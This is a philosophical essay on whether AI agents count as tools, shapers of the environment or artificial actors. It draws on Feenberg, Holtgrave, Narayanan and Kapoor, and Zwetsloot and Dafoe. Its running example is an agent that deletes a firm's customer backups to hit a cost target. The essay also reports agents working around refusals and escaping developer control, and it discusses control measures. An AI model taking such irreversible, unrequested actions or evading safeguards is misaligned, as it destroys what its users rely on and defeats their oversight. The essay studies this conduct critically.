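# Tool, environment or actor: whether agentic AI fits the categories of philosophy of technology

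## The three classical views of technology and what an AI agent is

Philosophy of technology studies what technology is and how it affects the people who live with it. Ernst Kapp, a German philologist and historian, first used the name in 1877, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. Philosophers have mostly described technology in one of three ways: as a neutral tool, as an environment that shapes how people live, or as a process that develops by its own logic. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps, acts through software or machines, and adjusts to the results. Such systems fit none of the three views easily, and some philosophers argue that they need a category of their own, the artificial actor, meaning an artefact that selects and pursues courses of action without being a person.

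An invented case illustrates the difficulty. A firm that sells booking software pays $50,000 a month for rented servers and storage. A manager gives an AI agent the login to the firm's cloud account and a single instruction, to cut the bill by a fifth. The agent shuts down some idle servers and moves other work to cheaper machines, which gets it about halfway to the target. It then finds a large store of backups, old copies of the customer database that no running program reads, and deletes them. The next bill is $39,500. Nobody had mentioned the backups to the agent, so it had been told neither to keep them nor that it could delete them.

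It seems wrong to say "the manager deleted the backups", since the manager never thought about them. "The agent deleted the backups" sounds better, but that doesn't show that the agent is an actor. People also say that the wind took the roof off, without concluding that the wind is an actor.

A similar case occurred in April 2026, when Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. As Baba Aissa recounted in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026), Crane held the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus responsible, among others, while people online blamed Crane. Each side relied on some view of what an agent is, whether or not anyone stated it.

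### Feenberg's chart

In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture for undergraduates in Japan, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003) placed the main theories of technology on a chart with two axes.

One axis is whether technology is neutral or value-laden. It is neutral if means and ends are completely separate, so that a device favours no use over any other, and value-laden if the means already belong to a way of life and bring some of its ends with them. Feenberg saw some merit in both views. Taking a device apart reveals causes and effects but no purpose, yet laboratory analysis of a 1,000-yen note won't show what makes it money either. The banknote is a good reply to people who think physics settles the matter, but it shows only that an object can have a social property that physics misses, and leaves open whether technologies in general have one.

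The other axis is about control. Technology is autonomous, in Feenberg's sense, if invention follows laws of its own, so that people still do the inventing but have no real freedom to decide what comes next. It is humanly controlled if people can decide the next step in its development according to their intentions.

| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Neutral** | Determinism (e.g. modernisation theory) | Instrumentalism (the liberal faith in progress) |
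| **Value-laden** | Substantivism (means and ends come linked in systems) | Critical theory (people can choose between such systems) |

Instrumentalism, the tool view, holds that technology is a neutral means whose ends come from its users. Feenberg's example is the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." The same gun can be used to rob a bank or enforce the law. He thought most people in modern societies assume this view without reflection. His earlier book *Critical Theory of Technology* splits neutrality into several claims that are usually made together: a tool is neutral between the ends it serves; it works equally well under any political system (a steam turbine is a steam turbine); it rests on causal truths that hold everywhere; and so one standard, efficiency, can measure it everywhere. The gun slogan depends only on the claim about ends. An instrumentalist can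 still refuse a technology on moral or religious grounds, but has to treat the refusal as a trade-off that reduces efficiency. On this view, values can limit the technical sphere from outside but don't change what happens inside it.

Determinists also regard technology as neutral, but they think humans do not control it. Feenberg had in mind Marx and the postwar modernisation theorists, who thought technical advance drives history. In their view, technology serves needs and extends faculties that all humans share, as the car extends the feet and the computer extends the brain. Knowledge of nature determines which advances are available, and society adapts to them.

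Feenberg used Japan to contrast these two positions. The Meiji state, which modernised the country from 1868, took an instrumentalist approach. It planned to import Western technology to gain power while keeping its traditional values, a policy known as *wakon yosai*. But the technology soon appeared to undermine those values. Feenberg counted this as support for determinism, though he added that the question remains open because people still dispute how distinctive Japan has remained. The episode seems to fit the next box at least as well, because if imported technology erodes a society's values, it may be neither neutral nor under human control.

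Substantivism is the view that technology carries values of its own and imposes a way of life. Feenberg explained it by contrasting religion with money. A religion commits its followers to a particular idea of the good life and rules out others, while money can buy almost anything and seems to fit into any life. Instrumentalists and determinists think technology is like money. Substantivists think it is like religion, so that a society that adopts it becomes devoted to efficiency and power, whatever it was devoted to before. Feenberg argued that even money favours some ways of living once it spreads far enough, since people who try to buy love are disappointed and those who build a whole life on money live poorly. Huxley's *Brave New World* depicts the extreme case, a society where factories produce people to fit their jobs. Martin Heidegger, the most famous substantivist, held that modern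 technology turns everything into raw material, including human beings.

Critical theory is Feenberg's own position. He agreed with the substantivists that technology is value-laden but denied that it always carries the same values. He compared efficiency to a picture frame, since every painting in a museum has one but no painting is there because of it. Weapons and medicines can both be efficient, but they differ in ways that a society can act on. Similarly, a country where people carry guns is a different social world from one where they don't, and legislation can decide between the two. Feenberg called this a "meta-choice", a choice about which values to build into the technical framework of everyday life rather than about how to use a particular gun.

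Feenberg's evidence that publics can make such choices is weaker than his argument. He cited neighbourhoods that resist nuclear power plants, and email, which skilled users added to the internet though its designers had not planned for it. The email example shows that users can redirect a technology, but this falls short of a public deciding on one. Feenberg himself called the hope of extending democracy to technology "problematic".

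The view that technology is neutral has lost ground among philosophers of technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the view that technology is value-laden as apparently the majority position. The tool view, though common sense among the public, therefore seems to be a minority view among specialists, which is a reason not to dismiss either side as obviously wrong.

### Tool, environment and autonomous technique on the chart

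The three everyday descriptions don't match the four boxes one for one. "Tool" corresponds to instrumentalism. "Autonomous technique" is the French thinker Jacques Ellul's idea that technical methods as a whole develop by their own logic, whatever people want. It belongs in the left-hand column, and in the lower box because Ellul thought the process overrode every competing value. Determinism, a more optimistic view, is in the box above it.

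The environment view, that technology matters chiefly by changing the conditions and incentives under which people act, is harder to place. In his book, Feenberg used the word "environment" to sum up the substantivists, for whom technology "has become an environment and a way of life". His example was fast food. A household that eats it no longer has the same daily occasion for coming together, though nobody claims that fast food caused the decline of the family dinner. An instrumentalist will answer that the food is nourishing and saves trouble. Feenberg replied that anyone who answers this way already treats eating as a matter of taking in calories, which is the cultural change in question.

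But critical theory also treats technologies as surroundings. In the 2003 lecture they are "frameworks for ways of life", and people can choose the framework. So the environment view covers the whole value-laden row of the chart, and anyone who holds it must still say whether people can change the environment. Researchers who study AI risk by looking at incentives and surroundings, rather than at a single culprit or faulty system, mostly assume that people can change them.

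It also follows that the three descriptions can all be true of one thing. The two axes represent separate questions, one about what a technology brings with it and one about who decides how it develops, and answering one leaves the other open. The descriptions can also apply at different levels. A gun is a tool to the person holding it. To the other people in the town, it is part of the conditions they live under, since it changes what they risk by starting an argument. To someone looking at two centuries of arms races, it is one product of a process that no government managed to stop. These descriptions conflict only when someone offers one of them as the whole truth about technology, as philosophers often have, because technology as such can't be both neutral and value-laden.

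Engineers who call AI agents "autonomous" mean something quite different from what Feenberg meant by autonomy. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as the degree to which a system's goal-directed behaviour proceeds without direct human intervention. This definition describes how a particular device operates, whereas Feenberg was describing how technology develops over decades. A country could therefore keep its AI industry under tight democratic control and still run agents that work for days unsupervised, and a technology could escape everyone's control even if each device did nothing until somebody pressed a button.

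So neither axis of Feenberg's chart captures what is odd about the cloud case. The control axis concerns which technologies people end up with, and nobody in the booking firm was choosing that. The case is odd because no person chose a specific action taken one afternoon. The chart has no place for such an action, because all four theories assume that when a device does something specific, somebody has used it to do so.

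### How an AI agent works

Many of the classic writers on technology treated it as a single phenomenon whose inner workings didn't matter to their arguments. That was a reasonable simplification when the subject was the steam engine's effect on society, but some disputes about AI agents depend on how the agents work internally.

The core of a current agent is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text. It takes in text and puts out text, so it can't delete anything on its own. The ordinary software around it, known as a scaffold, turns it into an agent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, builds the agents it tests by combining a model with a scaffold that gives it tools and manages the loop.

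In the booking firm, the process runs roughly as follows. The scaffold assembles a text that contains the manager's instruction, any standing rules from the firm or the developer, and a list of available tools with short descriptions. One tool fetches the bill, another lists the stored files, and another deletes a file. The model receives this text and outputs a request, in a fixed format, to fetch the bill. The scaffold carries out the request with the firm's login, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This time the output may be a short plan and a request to list idle servers. The scaffold adds each new result to the text, so the next output depends on it. If the cloud provider refuses a command, the scaffold adds the error message as well, and the model's next output will usually be some way around the problem. The loop stops when the model outputs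 a final report instead of a request, or when the run reaches a limit on time or length.

The growing text serves as the agent's short-term memory. For longer jobs, the scaffold also keeps notes or files that the agent can look up later, so an agent that finds an idle server on Monday doesn't have to find it again on Thursday.

Donta and colleagues describe the same thing more generally, as a closed loop of perception, cognition, planning and execution, with memory and tools attached. Perception turns raw inputs into a usable form, planning breaks a goal into feasible actions, execution carries them out, and the outcomes feed back into planning. Their example is a robot arm that meets an unexpected obstacle and must re-plan its movement. They draw these as separate modules, and in some robots they are. In an agent like the one in the cloud case, a single language model does most of the perceiving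 and planning, and the scaffold does the executing. Larger systems add a layer that splits a job into parts and assigns them to several agents.

This account explains the deletion in the same way as any other output. The list of stored files includes a large item that costs several thousand dollars a month and that nothing has read for a year. The text also contains an unmet target and a tool for deleting files, but nothing about backups. Deleting that item is a quick way to reach the target. A more careful model might well have stopped to ask, since the training data contains plenty of text about why firms keep backups. The manager also had chances to block the deletion, by supplying a login without the right to delete, a scaffold that waits for human approval before anything irreversible, or one more sentence of instruction.

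In the definition of an AI agent, "chooses" means only that no person fixed the step in advance and that the system's own processing of the situation produced it. Whether that amounts to choosing in any richer sense depends on how agency is defined, and philosophers disagree about that. Donta and colleagues go further than the definition used here by crediting agentic AI with formulating goals. In the cloud case, the agent formulated intermediate goals, such as finding storage that nobody reads, but the manager set the overall goal.

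### How much agents now do on their own

The standard measure is METR's time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. People regularly misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. METR gets the figure by timing skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, running agents on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the agents' success rate as the tasks get longer. When the agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than the people. The 50% rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent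 on the rest.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the new level at tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer, the models still fell short of people.

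Reports from workplaces are consistent with this. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported the company's figure that its agents finished 46% of the tasks researchers had delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding jobs involving inference, the running of trained models. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own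 office, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

A week-long horizon is compatible with a 46% success rate on half-day tasks because the tasks differ. METR's are self-contained, and a program can score most of them. Delegated office work depends on context that nobody has written down, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and under more holistic scoring. The cloud case has elements of both kinds of task. Anyone can check the size of the bill, but nobody had said that the backups were important, although everyone in the firm would have agreed that they were.

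Agents now have a great deal of latitude over the steps within a task and much less over which tasks to take on. Any account of what happened to the backups has to deal with that latitude, and there are four candidates. On the tool view, the manager deleted them by giving a careless instruction to a powerful instrument. On the environment view, the deletion matters less than the conditions that made it likely: agents are so cheap that firms hand over their accounts, rivals are doing the same, and staff have stopped checking. A follower of Ellul would see autonomous technique at work, because a measurable saving displaced a precaution whose value had not been quantified, in a firm that could hardly have refused to use agents for long. On the fourth view, the agent itself deleted the backups, acting in a sense that hammers and assembly lines do not, and therefore belongs to a new kind, the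 artificial actor.

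## The view that AI agents are tools

On the tool view, an AI agent is a complicated instrument, and whatever it does is something a person has done with it. Most defenders of this view hold that when someone uses an AI agent, the only actors are human. They have argued that agents get their goals from people, that agents look like actors only to those who can't use them well, and that people can keep agents under control. They rarely defend the older, broader claim that technology is neutral.

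### Ends and means

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) called this a common mistake. Margaryan defined an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and argued that no current machine does this. On this view, AI is neither a competitor to people nor a collaborator. Collaboration needs partners who can form comparable intentions and bear comparable responsibility. Margaryan also argued that talk of keeping a human "in the loop" tends to make the person part of the machine's process, and wanted the human "at the helm" instead, choosing the purpose and using AI to reach it. The essay quotes the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev,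 who wrote in 1933 that technology supplies only means and that the aims of life lie in the spirit.

Margaryan defined an agent this way but did not show that machines fail to meet the definition. An AI agent that writes a plan and revises it after an error has a kind of forethought.

Figà-Talamanca gave a fuller argument in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, which criticizes an influential account by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, operates without direct control and learns from experience. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. When the animal fetches food, neurons in the tentacle determine where it bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. So a tentacle meets all three conditions. But suppose a severed tentacle closed on a piece of food and curled, with the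 same movement and neural activity as when it was attached. The movement is fetching on a living octopus because it takes the food to the mouth. On the severed tentacle, it could be fetching, inspection or a twitch, and nothing in the tentacle determines which it is.

Figà-Talamanca concluded that an octopus's tentacle lacks functional unity, which a system has if it both generates goals and pursues them. The tentacle only pursues them, the brain only generates them, and the whole octopus does both. AI systems likewise only pursue goals. The software in a self-driving car works out routes and sends commands to the car, but this amounts to driving only because somebody wants to go somewhere. Figà-Talamanca proposed calling AI systems scaffolds, parts of their surroundings that people use to support their own thinking and acting. They are "responsive" scaffolds because they change their behaviour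 without further input, and "contested" ones because it is often unclear how far people control them and whose purposes they serve. A social media feed, for instance, finds posts for the user but also gathers data for the company. Figà-Talamanca accepted that a future general AI might have functional unity, or that several systems working together might, in which case the agent would be the group, not its members.

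A critic could object that a sailor's work also makes sense only as part of sailing a ship. Figà-Talamanca replied that an observer can recognise a purpose in a sailor's steering or calculating without observing the whole voyage, whereas a compass needle shows no purpose until somebody uses it. The cloud agent seems to resemble the sailor in this respect. A stranger reading a log of its commands, with the manager's instruction removed, would see that it fetched the bill, shut down idle servers, fetched the bill again, sorted the stored files by cost and deleted an expensive one that nobody read. The stranger could tell that this was an effort to save money. The octopus comparison therefore has to depend on where the goal came from, not on whether the behaviour makes sense by itself.

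The goal did come from the manager, but an accountant hired to cut the bill would get it from the manager too, and accountants aren't tools. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, offered a way to distinguish the accountant from the agent. When events make someone else's plan look absurd, a person carrying it out can step back, question it, and either come to hold it as their own or drop it. They argued that language models are "plot extenders", which carry forward whatever the preceding text set in motion and can't question the plot itself. This distinction is hard to test because current models do sometimes stop and query an instruction, and Archer and Suhendra would have to say that the query only continues the plot.

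An agent may also adopt subgoals that nobody foresaw. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that starts a coffee business because a person wants coffee delivered. Under the argument about ends, the business is still only a means. So is anything else an agent does to reach a goal a person gave it, including robbing a bank to pay its cloud computing bill. The argument is therefore hard to refute, but it does not help predict how an agent will behave.

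Choosing means can also involve choosing between ends. The booking firm wanted both a lower bill and the ability to recover its customers' data, though the manager had mentioned only the bill. By deleting the backups, the agent settled a conflict between these aims in a way the firm would have rejected, whereas a hammer doesn't choose between its user's aims. Van Biezen (2025) argued more generally in *AI is not a Tool* that people can no longer regard AI as a passive instrument once they delegate to it decisions they used to make themselves. The argument about ends is right that an agent's goals trace back to people, but people may not have decided how to trade those goals against the other things they care about.

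### The robot-painter and the toaster

In *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), Holtgrave asks whether philosophers have any reason to define a sense in which AI is an agent when a human agent is also involved, though Holtgrave doesn't deny that they could. For example, if someone misuses a toaster and burns their hair, the toaster's agency is a bad explanation of the burnt hair.

The main thought experiment is about a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. When told to draw a single line, the robot draws it, but when told to paint a whole picture, it often produces something other than what the painter ordered. Over time the painter learns to give finer instructions and what to expect from each, until the robot is one more device of the craft. A bystander who has watched the robot work later sees the picture in a gallery and tells a friend that a robot really made it. When the two confront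 the painter, the painter replies that painters draw lines with whatever they use, whether pencils, digital boards or robots. Holtgrave sided with the painter, arguing that if the bystanders could work the robot equally well, they would treat the picture as the painter's own and any flaw in it as the painter's mistake.

The argument seems to need three premises:

1. When a person and a device produce something together, we should call the device an agent only if this explains the result better than treating the person as the sole agent.
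2. Someone with enough practical knowledge of the device can explain its results, including the unwanted ones, by how the person used it.
3. People can acquire such knowledge of AI systems.

It follows that people who call an AI system an agent while a human is using it do so because they lack practical knowledge, which is knowledge of how to use the system rather than how it works inside. Holtgrave pointed out that photographers learn what a camera will do without studying its physics. The human can be the sole agent even if the system gives different outputs for the same input, just as a person who throws dice is the sole agent of a chance result. METR's results for GPT-5 give this some support, because the model was consistent on most tasks even near its limit, and users can learn a pattern like that. On the other tasks, using the model was closer to throwing dice. But unlike someone throwing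 dice, the manager didn't intend to leave the backups to chance.

Holtgrave took the account of tools from Heidegger, who held that a thing is a tool because of its place in a chain of uses, not because of its own properties. Hammers drive nails, nails join boards into walls, and walls keep out the weather. If builders began to print whole buildings, hammers would lose their place in this chain and would no longer be tools for building. An AI system, however much goes on inside it, becomes a tool in the same way, for example when doctors use its diagnoses to choose treatments.

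A labourer on a building site also has a place in such a chain. Holtgrave accepted that a labourer could be both a tool and an agent, but saw a difference when the construction fails, because it would be implausible to explain the failure by saying that the employer didn't know how to use the labourer.

I̶t̶ isn't always implausible.

Foremen do give orders that a more experienced foreman would have worded differently. A manager who has worked with the same assistant for twenty years may be able to predict what the assistant will do with any request, and to trace every disappointing result to the wording of the request. The three premises then imply that the assistant has become the manager's tool, which is absurd. Holtgrave can avoid this by saying that the argument applies only to the weaker kind of agent in a pair, and that the assistant has full human agency. But then the conclusion depends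 on a prior ranking of machines below people, and depends little on ignorance.

Another problem is that practical knowledge of AI agents includes knowledge of what they pursue. Holtgrave thought that people typically adopt what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, when they don't know how it works or how to use it. This is right for toasters, since a person who understands them has no need to treat them as wanting anything. But an engineer who knows cloud agents well knows that, given a savings target, they tend to go after whatever is large and unread, and that they look for a way round a refusal. The engineer knows more about what the agents pursue than the manager did, and so will probably talk more about their aims.

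### Narayanan and Kapoor on control

The best-known case for treating AI as a tool is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and called it a tool that people can and should keep under control, without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

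Unlike the instrumentalists on Feenberg's chart, Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "tool" to mean something neutral. They expect AI to worsen inequality and working conditions if societies handle it badly. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI can develop in several directions and that researchers should put more effort into helping workers and less into replacing them, which is close to Feenberg's own critical theory. Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism, particularly the idea that AI itself helps to determine its future.

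Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating capability from power. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But to escape human control, a system would also need power, the ability to change its surroundings, and they think people can limit its power. Those who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) doubt that anyone can keep power from very capable systems, so they concentrate on alignment, which means getting the systems to pursue the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather restrict what a system can do, regardless of its goals.

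They gave a limited role to two familiar safeguards, alignment and human approval. Relying on alignment leaves safety decisions to the AI. Having a human approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the human starts approving actions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They listed many measures between these extremes, most of which engineers already use elsewhere.

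| Measure | How it works | In the booking firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing | People test the system before deployment and at intervals | A trial run on a copy of the cloud account |
| Monitoring | People step in when behaviour departs from what they expect | An alert when the agent opens customer data |
| Least privilege | The system has only the access its task needs | A login that can stop servers but can't delete storage |
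| Circuit breaker | Operations stop automatically at a set threshold | A halt once deletions pass 1% of stored data |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system changes | A 30-day delay before a deletion becomes final |
| Escalation | The system refers risky or uncertain decisions to a person | A question to the manager about the unread files |

The 30-day delay alone would probably have saved the backups, and would have required one more month of storage. The list also includes fail-safes, mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

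Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to catch bad systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. *AI is not normal technology* replied that people have already given AI access to consequential decisions, citing its use by the US armed forces. The PocketOS deletion also supports this reply.

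The same post attacked the claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. It objected that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the pair. In chess, the human in such a pair stopped contributing in about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor had attributed the result in chess to the machine's speed and thought that few other tasks were like it. The post offered protein structure prediction and theorem proving as counterexamples, and I think they are good ones, because speed isn't what held people back in either.

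*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a related worry about an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives deferring to AI on most of their big decisions. An executive who approves whatever the AI recommends is still at the helm in Margaryan's sense, but does little to direct the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor offered the claim about control as a description of AI agents, a prediction, and a prescription for how to treat them. As a prescription, it is compatible with agents being actors, since firms apply least privilege to their own employees, who are clearly actors. Nor does a lack of control make something an actor, since nobody controls an avalanche. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* urges people to ensure that AI "remains a human tool", which makes sense as advice only if AI could become something else.

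As a description, the claim can be tested against evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor have qualified it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it didn't even seem particularly hard. They added that their framework would hold even if AI came to improve itself, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system. In February 2026, they and their co-authors proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability was lagging (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). By July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and he gave self-improvement as an example.

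Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) made a larger revision in September, after agents at AI companies had escaped their developers' control in several incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they argued that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident and that the company hadn't taken adequate precautions. But they no longer presented control as easy. They wrote that controlling more capable agents will take new research, usable tools and changes in how companies run themselves. They admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment, and describe themselves as cautiously optimistic.

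The revised position is more plausible but supports the tool view less. Needing heavy safeguards doesn't make something an actor, since nuclear reactors need them too. Unlike reactors, though, agents often look for ways around their safeguards when they meet a refusal.

### Gunkel's objection

The philosopher David Gunkel objects to the instrumental theory, which holds that artefacts are only tools serving human interests. He starts from Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human being. People now deal with social robots and learning systems that hold conversations. Gunkel accepts that the instrumental theory may be right about what these machines are, but thinks it doesn't account for their social role.

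A defender of the tool view can concede that people treat software as a companion and still hold that it is a tool. People name boats and shout at printers without concluding that either is more than equipment. Margaryan would add that the way people talk about AI affects how they design and regulate it, so if they have started treating software as a companion, they should change that habit rather than the theory. Gunkel's examples also have little to do with a program that deletes files and doesn't converse with anyone.

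This reply works for someone defending a claim about what machines are. It is less useful to someone whose argument rests on control, because that argument is also about how to treat machines, so its defender has to show that treating them as tools works better. A manager who thinks of an agent as software that does what it is told may see no need to mention the backups. One who thinks of it as a new employee might at least wonder what it doesn't know yet, but might also trust it more than anyone should trust a machine. Experiments are needed to find out which mistake is more common.

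### Who deleted the backups

On the tool view, the manager accidentally deleted the backups with an instrument they hadn't learned to use. The goal was the manager's. A more experienced user would have known that an agent with a savings target may treat unread storage as waste, and would have told it to leave the backups alone. The firm had also given the agent a login with permission to delete them.

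The manager had never thought about the backups, but this is no objection to the verdict. If an administrator types a delete command with a misplaced asterisk, which the computer interprets as "every file", people would still say that the administrator deleted the files, even though the administrator never thought about most of them.

The two accidents do differ, because the administrator's command determined which files would be deleted and the manager's instruction did not. Given the same instruction another time, the agent might have stopped at the idle servers and reported that it had missed the target. A defender of the tool view can attribute this variation to chance, as Holtgrave does with dice. But the choice of the backups wasn't random, because deleting them was an effective way to hit the target, and it is hard to explain the deletion without mentioning what the agent was trying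 to do.

The verdict also leaves open which people did it. The manager wrote the instruction, somebody else may have set up the login, and the developers trained a model that deletes things without asking. Figà-Talamanca's word "contested" fits here. If Jer Crane's complaint about the PocketOS deletion was really against the companies behind Cursor and Claude, Crane and the critics could all have held the tool view and disagreed only about who had made the mistake.

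## The view that AI is an environment that shapes what people do

Crane and the people who blamed Crane were all looking for whoever had made the mistake. On the environment view, that search often stops too early, because that person may have done what almost anyone would do under the same conditions. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe state this view of AI risk most clearly in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019).

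### The railways and the emergency brake

In 2019 most analysts divided the risks from AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI unethically, for instance to run a phishing campaign with faked voices. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division missed a great deal, because it covers only the last step in the chain of causes. It also leads governments towards policies that address only that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers and punishments for culprits.

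Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the First World War. The European powers planned to move their armies by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, these plans helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though many of the decisions were defensive. Nobody had misused the trains, and they worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example shows how a technology could do harm in this way but does not prove that the railways did.

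AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack by having weapons that would survive it. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared losing its weapons might use them first in a crisis. AI would then make nuclear war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Incentives also affect how people build and run AI systems. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of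 cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted that more or better engineers might have helped, but argued that the pressures had to change as well.

### What if one agent had behaved differently?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the three approaches by what each would change. People who study misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or access, while those who study accidents want engineers to be more careful or competent. Both groups assume that changing one agent's behaviour could greatly reduce the chance of harm. People who take the structural perspective assume that it would often make almost no difference. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

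To illustrate the test, suppose twenty companies are racing to put self-driving cars on the road, and the race leads each to cut enough corners that it has an independent 5% chance of killing someone in a given year. The chance of at least one fatal crash is about 64%. If one company becomes perfectly safe, the chance falls to about 62%, or less far if that company loses customers to the others. If a regulation halves the risk at all twenty, the chance falls to about 40%. So the risk across the industry is structural by this test. But the risk to a pedestrian in front of one company's car depends on that company's decision about its brakes.

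This makes the Uber crash a less clear example than the railways, since anyone with authority over the brake could have left it on. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, avoids the problem by treating structure as a perspective on any risk, not as a separate category. The crash can then be partly an accident and partly the result of incentives, and it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The post compares the avalanche argument to Andrew Critch's idea of processes that produce the same result regardless of which agents take part.

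A commenter objected that even "accident" was too generous, because the engineers almost certainly realised the car would be less safe. The discussion then turned to a legal scale that includes recklessness, where someone knows there is a chance of harm, and negligence, where they should have known. The engineers look reckless on that scale. The incentives don't excuse them, but they do give reason to expect similar behaviour from other engineers under the same pressure.

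Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their perspective "structural" to contrast it with the other two, which focus on "agency". The agents they had in mind were a malicious user and a careless engineer, not the AI. Even when an AI system behaved in unintended ways, they considered changing only the engineer's behaviour. This was natural in 2019, since their examples of AI included face recognition and translation, and nobody gave a translation program a goal to pursue unsupervised.

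No single agent can remove a structural risk, so the remedy has to change many agents' behaviour together. Within a country, legislatures and courts can do this through regulation and liability. It is harder between countries because no authority governs them all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited Bob Work, a US defence policymaker, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. But they also pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can agree on limits. Their position is close to critical theory on Feenberg's chart.

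### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were concerned with what AI does to its surroundings. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), a group of social scientists and computer scientists, made a bolder claim about what AI is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, they argued that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use information that other people have gathered. They considered it a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents.

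A cultural technology, in this sense, changes how people pass on what they know, as printing did. A social technology coordinates the decisions of many people, as a market does. Classifying a model as a cultural or social technology leaves open how large its effects will be. Steam power transformed culture without being a cultural technology, and a new cultural technology such as Wikipedia may have only limited effects.

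The comparison with markets depends on what prices do. Suppose a frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop. The price rises, so cafés waste less coffee and growers in Vietnam plant more. None of them needs to know about the frost, because the price gives them the information that affects their decisions. Consumption falls and production shifts across the world without anyone planning it. The economist Friedrich Hayek described prices as summaries of economic relations too complicated for anyone to grasp.

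A price is also "lossy", which Farrell and colleagues define as incomplete, selective and impossible to invert. Someone who sees only the price of coffee can't infer the frost, since a dock strike could have produced the same price. These omissions can do harm. Before 2008, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability that led to the financial crisis was building.

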